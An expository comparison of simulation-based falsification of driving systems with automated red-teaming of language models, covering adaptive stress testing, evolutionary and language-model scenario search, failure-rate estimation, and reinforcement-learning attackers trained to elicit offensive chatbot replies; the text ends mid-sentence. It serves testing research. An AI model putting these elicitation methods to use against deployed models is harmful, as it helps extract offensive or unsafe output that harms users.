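# Falsification of driving systems and automated red-teaming of language models compared

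## What the two kinds of testing have in common

Falsification is the search for an input or disturbance that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Engineers use it to test automated vehicles and aircraft systems in simulation. For example, a search algorithm varies the movements of other road users or the errors of the sensors until the simulated vehicle fails. Automated red-teaming applies a similar method to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A program, which usually includes a second language model, searches for inputs that cause undesired behaviour in the model being tested. The two practices developed in different research communities with different vocabularies, but they share most of their components. They also share a limitation. Because the search targets failures, it produces them far more often than ordinary use does, so its results do not directly show how often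 the system will fail in ordinary use.

### A crosswalk and a chatbot

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road while a pedestrian walked across. At every time step, the search algorithm set the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and four errors in the car's measurements of her position and velocity. After each crossing, it scored the outcome and tried again with different values, favouring movements close to those of a pedestrian who holds her course. It found a collision from each of the three starting arrangements. In one, the pedestrian began farther back and hardly changed course, and the car hit her because its driving program reacted only to people already in the road. In another, she walked out and then turned towards the car.

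*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test of a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote opening questions, the chatbot replied, and a smaller model estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The researchers then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, giving it a larger reward the higher this estimate was. Before this training, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. The figure passed 40% under the training setting that held the question writer least tightly to its original language. By then, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these were variants of asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

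### The shared template

Both experiments have the same structure. The system under test is the driving system or language model whose failures the testers want to find, and the input space is the set of inputs they may vary. A failure criterion separates bad outcomes from acceptable ones. A search objective scores each attempt, and a search algorithm uses the scores to pick the next one. The result is a list of failing inputs.

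| Part | Crosswalk (Koren and colleagues) | Chatbot (Perez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Driving program with simulated sensors | Chatbot built on Gopher |
| Space of inputs | Pedestrian accelerations and sensor errors at each time step | Questions in ordinary English |
| Failure criterion | Any collision with a pedestrian | A classifier rates the reply offensive |
| Search objective | A collision reached by movements as ordinary as possible | Offensive replies, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model's language |
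| Search algorithm | Tree search or deep reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning of the question writer |
| Output | Collision trajectories | Questions with offensive replies |

The objective needs to be finer-grained than the failure criterion. If every safe run scored the same, the algorithm could not tell a near miss from an uneventful drive, and the search would be little better than guessing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts a cost function at the centre of its account of the field. A common choice for collisions is the miss distance, the gap between the two parties at their closest approach. In the crosswalk test, a run that ended without a collision lost points in proportion to the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. The classifier's probability serves the same purpose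 for the chatbot, because the search can treat a reply rated 0.4 as closer to a failure than one rated 0.01.

In both kinds of testing, a flawed criterion for failure produces flawed results. Koren and colleagues counted any collision as a failure, but in two of their three scenarios they blamed the pedestrian and concluded that the result gave the car's designer nothing to fix. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its successes a question about how to tell whether one's cat is a good friend. The model replied that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier gave that reply a toxicity probability of 0.987.

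The two kinds of testing differ in how much chance affects the outcome, which matters for the mathematics. In the crosswalk simulation, the search controls every source of chance, so the same six numbers at each step always lead to the same outcome. A chatbot usually samples its replies at random, so a given question causes a failure with some probability between zero and one.

### The exposure model and four tasks

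To account for how common an input is, the template also needs an exposure model, which is a probability distribution $p(x)$ over the situations or inputs $x$ that the system will meet in use. Corso and colleagues attach such a distribution to the disturbances in their framework and note that testers can build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. In a driving simulation, $x$ is normally a whole sequence of disturbances, one per time step.

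Even when testers have a $p(x)$, it may not be correct. The crosswalk study assumed that pedestrian accelerations and sensor errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that on average a pedestrian keeps her course. Koren and colleagues chose the curve's spread so that simulated pedestrians would get across the street, and they acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour may depend on where the car is and whether she is paying attention. The collision they call "most likely" is the most likely one under their assumed distribution.

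The chatbot study has no $p(x)$. Its question writer is a proposal distribution, written $q(x)$, which is the distribution the test cases actually come from. Perez and colleagues write that if no question drew a harmful reply, that would be evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". They also warn that a kind of failure that appears only a few times among the generated questions may occur more often in deployment.

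Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks of safety validation, and finding the distribution over failures is a fourth. $F$ denotes the set of inputs that lead to failure.

The first task, falsification in the strict sense, is to find any $x$ in $F$. It requires a simulator and a failure criterion, but no exposure model. This can be a demanding test for a mature aircraft system, where even one counterexample is notable, but failures of a car in a city are too easy to find for the test to be informative. Corso said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash".

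The second task is to find the most likely failure,

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in F} p(x).$$

Now the testers need an exposure model, but it only has to rank failures correctly by probability. Multiplying every value of $p(x)$ by the same constant would not change the ranking. The search also becomes harder, because it cannot stop at the first failure and has to continue until a more probable one seems unlikely to exist.

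Repairing only the most likely failure, $x^{*}$, can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose a car fails in 101 distinct situations. One has a probability of 3 in a million per trip. The other hundred are variations on a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The first situation is thirty times as likely as any of the others, but the cyclist situations together account for 10 of every 13 failures.

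Seeing this requires the distribution of inputs given failure,

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{x \in F\}}{P_{\text{fail}}},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x \in F\}$ equals 1 for failing inputs and 0 for all others. This is the exposure model with everything safe cut away and the remainder scaled up to sum to one. (For a chatbot with random replies, the probability that $x$ draws a bad reply takes the place of the indicator.) To sample from it, a search has to reach every kind of failure and return each in its natural proportion, which is a much taller order than finding one peak.

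A search method can produce failures often without producing a representative sample of them. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander by random simulation, then measured what share of them had a search result close by. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely path to failure, produced a failure in 91% of its runs after training but came close to only about 3% of the 1,000. Their own method, a generative model trained to imitate the whole distribution of failures, produced a failure in 67% of its runs and came close to 88%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to adaptive stress testing, which is not designed to cover the whole distribution.

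The last task is to estimate the probability of failure itself,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{x \in F\}\big],$$

the average of the indicator over inputs from the exposure model. This is the denominator of the previous formula, and it asks for more than the numerator does. Someone who knows $p(x)$ only up to a constant can still compare one failure with another, and so can in principle sample failures in the right proportions. The failure probability compares failures with everything else that happens, including the vast majority of uneventful trips, so here the exposure model has to be right in absolute terms. Any region of failures that the search has missed also lowers the estimate, and no trace of the omission appears in the result.

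### Why random testing is too slow

With an exposure model in hand, the obvious way to estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ is to draw $N$ inputs from $p(x)$, run them all and count the failures. The method is unbiased and needs no cleverness. Its trouble is cost. The standard error of the estimate, relative to the failure probability itself, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P_{\text{fail}}}{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}}$$

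when failures are rare. The product $N P_{\text{fail}}$ is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 of them. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 10 million trials.

A weaker claim requires fewer trials. About 300,000 trials without a failure are enough to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. But if even one failure occurs in those trials, more are needed, and testers must start the count again for every new version of the software.

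Delecki and colleagues needed true failures to compare their method against, so they ran 2 billion simulated landings of a lunar lander that failed about 5.6 times in 10 million landings. These runs would have taken one fast processor core 520 days, even though the lander is a simple two-dimensional benchmark. A simulator that renders camera images of city traffic needs far more computation per run.

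Random sampling was practical for the early chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested. They generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 drew offensive replies, a failure rate of 3.7%. At that rate, about 2,600 questions are enough to estimate the failure rate with the same 10% precision. Random sampling becomes impractical only as failures become rare, and developers of both kinds of system are trying to make them rare.

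### Two lineages

Falsification comes from control engineering. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2007) give the example of air-traffic control, with aircraft cruising under a protocol that resolves conflicts. The classical aim was verification, a formal guarantee that the system can never reach an unsafe state. Verification becomes very hard as systems grow, so in *Hybrid systems* (2009), the journal version of their work, Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi searched instead for a trajectory that does reach an unsafe state, using a robotic system with over a million modes. Work in aviation added an interest in how likely a failure is. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) looked for the most likely routes to a near mid-air collision with a prototype collision avoidance system, and Koren and colleagues applied the method to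 cars. The available tools lagged behind this research. Stanford HAI reported in 2022 that only two of the nine that Corso and colleagues surveyed went beyond plain falsification.

Automated red-teaming of language models dates from February 2022, when Perez and colleagues published their method. Its origins differ from those of driving falsification. One was research on adversarial examples, small edits that make a classifier err, which in text often produced gibberish. Another was testing by hand, which became somewhat more urgent after hostile users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist tweets and the company withdrew it. In September 2022 the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks by human testers with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which found that models trained on human feedback became harder to break as their size increased. Neither research on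 adversarial examples nor testing by hand had much need for an exposure model, because the testers wanted to find what a hostile user might find, and hostile users don't choose questions according to how often they normally arise.

### From found failures to failure rates

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), a paper on falsification, gives a short proof of how much a search can distort the failure rate, even with a perfectly accurate simulator. Suppose the system can fail only when the starting situation lies in some region $A$, and then fails with probability $\varepsilon$. If real use enters $A$ with probability $\delta$, the true failure rate is $\varepsilon\delta$. The failure rate in a search that draws its starting situations from a distribution $q$ is instead $\varepsilon\,q(A)$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 20%, $\delta$ is 1 in 10,000 and the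 search starts half its runs in $A$, one run in ten fails, while in real use the system fails once in 50,000 trips.

A tester who knows both $p$ and $q$ can correct the distortion by giving each failure the importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The chatbot's testers had only $q$. Its two failure rates, 3.7% and over 40%, came from testing the same model with two different question writers, neither built to resemble its users. Without $p(x)$, it is unclear whether a list of found failures can be used to estimate how often failure will happen.

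## How search finds failures in driving systems

Before an algorithm can search for failures, engineers have to describe the driving situation as a list of numbers that the algorithm can change. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) distinguish levels of description. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of a car". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, and a simulator can run it.

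*Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians in poor visibility. Each scenario consists of five numbers: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (3.5 to 18 km/h), the pedestrian's direction of travel, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position, 20 to 85 metres ahead of the car and 2 to 15 metres to one side. Weather, road shape and parked cars also affect such a system, but the search varied only the car and the pedestrian because the simulator did not let a program change anything else.

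Five numbers determine the whole run because both parties move at constant speed. The crosswalk test of Koren and colleagues uses six numbers per pedestrian at every time step, so a 100-step run requires 600 numbers for one pedestrian and 1,200 for two. This difference probably explains much of why the two groups use different algorithms.

### From a requirement to a score

Miss distance covers only one requirement, that the car should hit nobody. Many requirements have several clauses or concern timing, and engineers often write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They can then grade each run by its robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. The size of the value gives the margin.

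The calculation works through the formula clause by clause. "The gap exceeds half a metre" has a margin equal to the gap minus half a metre. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. The robustness of "the gap is always above zero" is therefore the smallest gap in the run, which is the miss distance.

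For an example with three clauses, take the automated emergency braking system that Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested. The system fails if a pedestrian comes within 50 cm of its field of view, the camera software is more than 50% certain that she is a pedestrian, and the car still hits her at over 30 km/h. Failure needs all three clauses, so the requirement holds as long as one of them is false, and its robustness is the largest of three margins. The margins have different units, and dividing each by its threshold makes them comparable:

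$$\rho = \max\left(\frac{d-50}{50},\ \frac{0.5-c}{0.5},\ \frac{30-v}{30}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the field of view in centimetres, $c$ is the certainty and $v$ is the impact speed in km/h. Suppose the pedestrian is in full view ($d=0$), the software's certainty is 80%, and the car hits her at 24 km/h. The margins are −1, −0.6 and +0.2, so $\rho$ is 0.2 and the run narrowly passes, because this requirement covers only serious impacts. At 36 km/h the last margin is −0.2, so $\rho$ is −0.2 and the run fails.

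This score would guide a search badly. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues record an impact speed of −1 when there is no collision. With the pedestrian in full view, $\rho$ is therefore 1.03 whether the car misses her by ten centimetres or ten metres, so the score gives the search no direction until it finds a collision by chance. Taking the maximum also discards two of the three margins. Engineers can address these problems by adding a distance term or tracking several quantities separately.

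### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a sequence of moves. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly acts, reaches a new state and collects a reward. The agent here is the search algorithm, which controls the car's surroundings.

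At each step of a run, the algorithm chooses a disturbance $a_t$, which in the crosswalk test consists of the pedestrian's accelerations and the sensor errors. The simulator applies the disturbance, the driving program reacts, and the simulator reports how probable the disturbance was under the exposure model and whether the run has reached a failure. The algorithm needs no access to the simulator's inner workings. Because the disturbances determine everything that would otherwise be random, the list of past disturbances is enough to identify the current state, and replaying the list from the start of the run reproduces that state.

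With the optional training aids mostly left out, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s_t) & \text{if time has run out without one} \\ \log p(a_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is large, and $f$ measures how far from failure the run ended.

The third line is what steers the search towards likely failures. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum:

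$$\sum_{t} \log p(a_t) = \log \prod_{t} p(a_t) = \log p(\text{path}).$$

The logarithm also rises whenever the probability rises. So if two paths both end in failure, the more probable one has the higher total reward, and the most probable failure has the highest total of all.

The penalty for ending without a collision is necessary because an ordinary crossing loses very few points along the way and would otherwise score higher than every collision. In the crosswalk test, a run without a collision lost 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every unit of distance left between car and pedestrian. The largest loss among the collision paths that the solvers returned was 161 points.

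In the crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues penalized each step by $\log(1+M)$ instead of using its log-probability. Here $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the disturbance lies from the average one relative to the usual spread. They call this a proxy for probability, but it can change which path ranks first. Suppose the same collision could result from either one jolt with $M=3$ or three nudges with $M=1$ each, with no disturbance at any other step. Under a bell curve, a disturbance lowers a step's log-probability by $M^2/2$. The jolt therefore lowers the path's log-probability by 4.5 and the three nudges lower it by 1.5, which makes the nudges about 20 times as likely. The crosswalk reward penalizes the jolt by 1.39 and the nudges by 2.08, so it ranks the jolt first. The collisions that the study presents as most likely are therefore the best under a score that favours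 short, sharp disturbances, and they may not be the most probable even under the study's own pedestrian model.

### Two solvers at the crosswalk

Any algorithm that maximises total reward can serve as the solver, and Koren and colleagues compared two.

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances. In each iteration it descends from the root and at every fork takes the disturbance with the highest value of

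$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward after disturbance $a$ in state $s$, and the two $N$ terms count visits to the state and to that branch. The first part favours branches with high estimated reward, the second favours rarely tried branches, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. When the descent reaches a new state, the algorithm adds it to the tree, simulates the rest of the run and updates the estimates for the branches it followed. In the crosswalk test, each branch stood for a seed, a number that starts a random number generator, and the simulator drew all the disturbances for that step from the seed.

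Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. The network takes in the relative position and velocity of the car and pedestrian and outputs the centre of a bell curve. The program draws the next disturbance from that curve and repeats the process until the run ends. After a batch of runs, it adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to good results more probable. The training method, trust region policy optimization, limits how much each adjustment can change the network's behaviour.

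The driving program was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. The modified version treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues counted simulator steps because simulation was the bottleneck. A path score closer to zero means the disturbances were more ordinary.

| Starting arrangement | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Path score, tree search | Same path, sensor errors removed | Path score, deep learning |
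|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre line | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely path than tree search every time. Much of its lead came from sensor errors. Tree search used a single seed to set all the disturbances, so it could not remove the small sensor errors without also changing the pedestrian's movement, and these errors added up over a long run. With the errors set to zero, tree search's deficit in the first arrangement shrank from 69 points to 9. The single seed also linked the movements of the two pedestrians. In the third arrangement, tree search made the pedestrian whom the car never hit accelerate sharply across the road,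 which needlessly made the path less likely.

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. That holds for the first and third arrangements, but in the second it needed 43%. The tree-search figures are also an average over 100 runs multiplied by 100, to allow for the repetition needed to trust the result, and the paper describes no such allowance for deep reinforcement learning. Without the multiplication, tree search found its first collision in the second arrangement after about 18,500 steps, while deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 to converge. So where a collision was easy to reach, tree search found one faster, although the path it returned was less likely.

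Both solvers worked from one starting arrangement at a time, and the worst arrangement may be one that nobody tried. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore gave the network the starting conditions as an input, using five numbers for the positions and speeds of the pedestrian and the car. They trained one network on starting conditions drawn at random from the full ranges. The network had a memory of its past disturbances, so it no longer needed the simulator's internal state.

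They split each of the five ranges in half, which gave 32 boxes, and ran the older solvers from the centre of each box. Tree search found collisions in 21 boxes and the original network in 29. The new network found collisions in 25 boxes when it started from the centres, and in all 32 when it could start anywhere inside a box. Its paths from the centres were still more likely, with an average score of −148, against −193 for tree search and −230 for the original network. The most likely collision started away from the centres, so a search on this grid could not have found it. A finer grid would require many more searches, with three values per range already requiring 243.

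Koren and colleagues claim a further benefit for their 2020 formulation, that the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This holds only if the search has found the global maximum, and they warn that it can settle on a local one. They also say the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm works on a set of concrete scenarios, called the population. It simulates each scenario, gives the result a fitness score, and selects the best scenarios as parents. Crossover combines parameter values from two parents. If one parent has a car at 70 km/h and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and the other has a car at 40 km/h and a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, a child might have a car at 70 km/h and a pedestrian 60 metres ahead. Mutation makes small random changes, for example from 70 to 73 km/h. The algorithm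 then selects the next generation from the children and the existing scenarios by fitness, and repeats the cycle until the time budget runs out.

This procedure doesn't require an exposure model. In the pedestrian-warning test, a person sprinting across the road at 18 km/h counted as much as one walking at 5 km/h if the results were equally dangerous. Only the parameter ranges exclude implausible scenarios, and within those ranges the search ignores how likely each scenario is.

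In the same test, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched on three scores at once, minimising the pedestrian's distance from the warning areas in front of the car, the estimated time to collision, and the distance between pedestrian and car. They looked for Pareto-optimal scenarios, in which no score can improve without another getting worse, so the search produces a set of scenarios that are dangerous in different ways. Adding the scores together would mix seconds with metres and hide the combinations that engineers care about, such as a pedestrian right at the edge of the camera's view.

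Simulation takes up most of the running time, so the researchers trained neural networks, called surrogates, to predict the three scores. For each new scenario, the surrogates give an optimistic and a pessimistic prediction. If a scenario has little chance of reaching the best group, the search drops it without simulating it, but the final selection always relies on real simulations. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed that, given the same candidates, this search selects the same scenarios as a search without surrogates, as long as no true score is better than its optimistic prediction. If one is, the search may discard a dangerous scenario without anybody noticing. In their experiments, the surrogates improved the quality of the test cases within a limited time budget. The search did better than random generation and found several apparent errors that the company's manual tests had missed.

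The 2018 emergency-braking test added a way to learn where failures occur. Its scenarios combine five continuous values for the car and pedestrian with settings for precipitation, fog, visibility and road shape. The settings allow 11,242 combinations, and one simulation takes 1.2 minutes on average. Simulating each combination once, with a single arrangement of the car and pedestrian, would take more than nine days.

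Ben Abdessalem and colleagues alternated between running an evolutionary search and fitting a decision tree to all the scenarios so far. A decision tree divides scenarios into groups by a series of simple questions, such as whether the road curves or whether the car's speed exceeds some value. The researchers call groups with a high share of failures critical regions. The next round of evolution concentrated on these regions, and its results improved the tree. This cycle repeated until the budget ran out.

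The combined method found 78% more distinct failing scenarios than an evolutionary search without the trees. Three engineers at the partner company that supplied the system also said that the descriptions of the regions helped them debug it and identify useful hardware changes. This is thin evidence of usefulness, but a description of a region does give an engineer more to work with than a list of crashes. The search may neglect other regions by concentrating on known ones, and a count of failures cannot rule that out.

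*Testing autonomous cars for feature interaction failures* uses a search with many objectives to find cases in which several functions of one car, each with its own requirements, interfere with each other. Domain experts judged the failures it found to be real faults that nobody had identified by analysing the functions and their requirements.

In much of this work, the weather and light stay the same throughout a run. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* presents MORLAT, a method that combines many-objective search with reinforcement learning to change the environment during the simulation. Adaptive stress testing also changes the surroundings from step to step.

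### Language models as scenario writers

Numerical search can only vary the parameters that engineers have defined. If no parameter describes a parked lorry, the search will never find a failure in which a pedestrian steps out from behind one. Language models can generate new situations, and researchers have taken up the idea quickly. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use language models and other generative models to test driving systems, mostly by creating or altering scenarios.

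Language models are much worse at fine adjustment. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, point out that a language model asked to change the value 1.5 will probably answer 1 or 2, and rarely something like 1.7. This is a handicap when a small change would turn a near miss into a crash. Their method keeps a database of scenarios, ranked by how badly the system under test performed. It therefore makes small random changes to scenarios close to failure, without using a language model. For the others, a language model reads the scenario along with examples of earlier unsuccessful changes, explains step by step how the system might fail, and writes a bolder variation. The boundary between the two groups depends on the failure rate, so when failures become scarcer, fewer scenarios count as close to failure and more go to the language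 model. Xu and colleagues tested the method on five control programs, including two for driving, and report that it found clearly more failures than their baselines did.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ScenGE, a method that starts with a description of a harmless scene, such as a car driving around a corner. A language model with 32 billion parameters adds one dangerous road user. To keep the threat plausible, it draws on 27 traffic regulations, 100 questions from driving-licence tests and 14 common types of situation that precede crashes. A template turns the result into code for the CARLA driving simulator.

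Numerical optimisation then makes the scene harder. The program adds ten background vehicles and selects the four that most influence the encounter. It adjusts their paths in small steps to crowd the car under test, keep the motion smooth, and block the car's view of the dangerous road user.

Liu and colleagues compared ScenGE with five other methods on eight basic traffic situations, using 800 scenarios per method and three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning. ScenGE's scenarios led to a collision 82.0% of the time. The paper's headline improvement of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between this rate and the average for the other five methods. Four of those are numerical methods that use no language model, and their rates ranged from 40.1% to 49.3%. The fifth, ChatScene, is an earlier method that does use one, and it reached 75.1%. ChatScene had therefore already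 achieved most of the gain over the numerical methods, and ScenGE added 6.9 points.

The result also depends on the system under test. The three driving programs are fairly simple. LMDrive, a driving system built on a large model that handles both images and language, scored 87.7 ± 2.4 on ordinary routes and 80.4 ± 5.5 on the full ScenGE scenarios, so the reported ranges overlap slightly. Liu and colleagues also rebuilt two of the scenarios on a closed road with a real vehicle and ran each 15 times. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 73.3% of the runs, and it failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. These tests are good evidence that those two situations are dangerous outside the simulator, but they provide little evidence about the other 798 scenarios.

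In the most recent work, language models do more of the search. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) run language models on a laptop to test autonomous systems in general. One model proposes a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of its environment, and a second, independent model criticises it so that the first can revise it. After each simulation, the program either varies a scenario that exposed a weakness or prompts for a new one. Hodge and colleagues argue that evolutionary algorithms need extensive configuration and trial and error, and that reinforcement learning needs millions of training rounds and a complicated reward. They report a higher yield of edge cases than baseline methods.

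Language models save engineers much of the work of designing parameters, and they reach situations that nobody had parameterised. It is less clear how much computing they need. Song and colleagues list heavy computing requirements among the common problems, along with poor handling of specialised tasks and of situations that are rare in the training data. That last problem is a particular concern for a method meant to find rare situations. Hodge and colleagues, however, call their laptop system cheap. Liu and colleagues give every method the same number of scenarios but do not compare the computing time needed to produce them, so their collision rates do not show which method finds the most failures in a given amount of computing time.

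### A path, a population or a sampler

The methods also differ in their output, which affects whether engineers can later weight the failures by how often they would occur. Tree search returns a path, one sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. Engineers can calculate its probability density under the exposure model, but a single path does not show how wide a range of similar sequences would also end in failure.

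Deep reinforcement learning returns both a path and a trained network that engineers can run repeatedly to sample more paths. The network draws each disturbance from a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, so for a given starting state engineers can calculate $q(x)$ for a whole run and then the importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$. However, the samples can cover the possible failures poorly. In the lunar-lander comparison by Delecki and colleagues, adaptive stress testing often produced failures but came near very few of the known ones. Importance weights can correct for how often a sampler produces each kind of failure, but in practice they cannot make up for the kinds it almost never produces.

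Evolutionary search returns a population of scenarios, and its $q(x)$ is hard to write down because each scenario's survival depends on the others that were in the population during the search. Engineers could avoid needing $q(x)$ by using the critical regions from the braking study. With an exposure model, they could calculate how often traffic enters a region, run random simulations inside it to see how often the system fails there, and multiply the two figures. The result would cover only failures inside the regions the search found.

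A language model used in this way is also a sampler, but how often it produces each situation depends on its training text and on a prompt requesting dangerous situations. Many wordings can describe the same traffic situation, so the model's word probabilities do not directly give $q(x)$ for it. ScenGE then uses numerical optimisation to move the vehicles again. Engineers receive a list of dangerous situations and would need another source, such as traffic records, to find out how often those situations occur.

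## How search finds failures in language models

In a driving simulation, moving a pedestrian by ten centimetres usually produces a similar run with a slightly different gap between the car and the pedestrian. Text has no comparable small step. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's number is only a label, so token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 40,000. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording can leave the answer unchanged. Testers can estimate how similar two prompts are by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly represent what a text is about. However, prompts with similar embeddings may still get very different answers.

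A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to list. Driving scenarios are also too numerous to list, since speeds and positions vary continuously. But neighbouring scenarios tend to have similar outcomes, so one run gives evidence about many others, whereas testing one prompt gives much less evidence about its neighbours.

Refusals make the search even harder. A model may refuse two harmful requests in the same words even though one would succeed after a slight change and the other is hopeless. Both then score close to zero, so the score can't guide the search toward the more promising request. The robustness score for emergency braking had the same weakness.

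Because a chatbot's answers vary by chance, each prompt has an elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer shows the undesired behaviour. If that probability is 10%, a single trial misses the failure nine times out of ten, and a tester needs 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A search that tries many prompts once each and keeps the one with the worst answer may also, by chance, keep a prompt that normally gets a harmless reply.

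Testers with access to a model's weights can use gradients to choose which tokens to swap into a prompt, although the resulting prompts are often unreadable. Most other methods have a second language model write the prompts, which limits the search to fairly ordinary sentences.

### Sampling and filtering

The simplest method needs no feedback. A generator model writes many prompts, the target answers them, and a judge picks out the failures. In 2022, Perez and colleagues first used this method to produce the half-million questions that had a failure rate of 3.7%. They called it zero-shot generation because the generator saw no examples of questions that had caused failures. They then used the results to build three stronger methods.

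Few-shot generation put five earlier questions into the generator's instructions as examples, sampled with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 0.1. A question with $r=0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with $r=0.1$. Supervised learning adjusted the generator's weights to make the questions that had already succeeded more probable. Reinforcement learning trained this adjusted generator further by trial and error, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

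For comparison, Perez and colleagues used 2,598 opening questions that paid human testers had written to provoke chatbots.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot generation | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
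| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The researchers also tried a generator with 7 billion parameters, one fortieth the size of the original. They used few-shot generation with a much lower $T$, so that the examples were almost always successful questions. The generator's questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, nearly matching reinforcement learning with the strong penalty, and 79.1% of its three-word sequences were unique. However, the rate of offensive replies was this high partly because 36.1% of the questions were themselves offensive.

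Zero-shot questions have an advantage over guided search because they do not depend on the judge. Perez and colleagues could therefore search the same half-million replies for a different kind of failure, and found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. Questions optimised to provoke insults would probably have been much less useful for finding copied text.

If the chatbot had failed on only one question in a million, the half-million questions would probably have contained no failures. The other three methods would have had almost nothing to learn from, because they all start from failures that sampling has found.

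### Training an attacker

The trained question writer received a reward of $R=-\log(1-r)$ for each question. This reward barely changes among harmless replies, where raising $r$ from 0.1% to 1% adds less than 0.01, but it rises steeply among near-certain failures, where raising $r$ from 90% to 99% adds 2.3.

With this reward alone, the ideal strategy is to ask the single best question over and over. The penalty is there to prevent that. In simplified form, the training maximises

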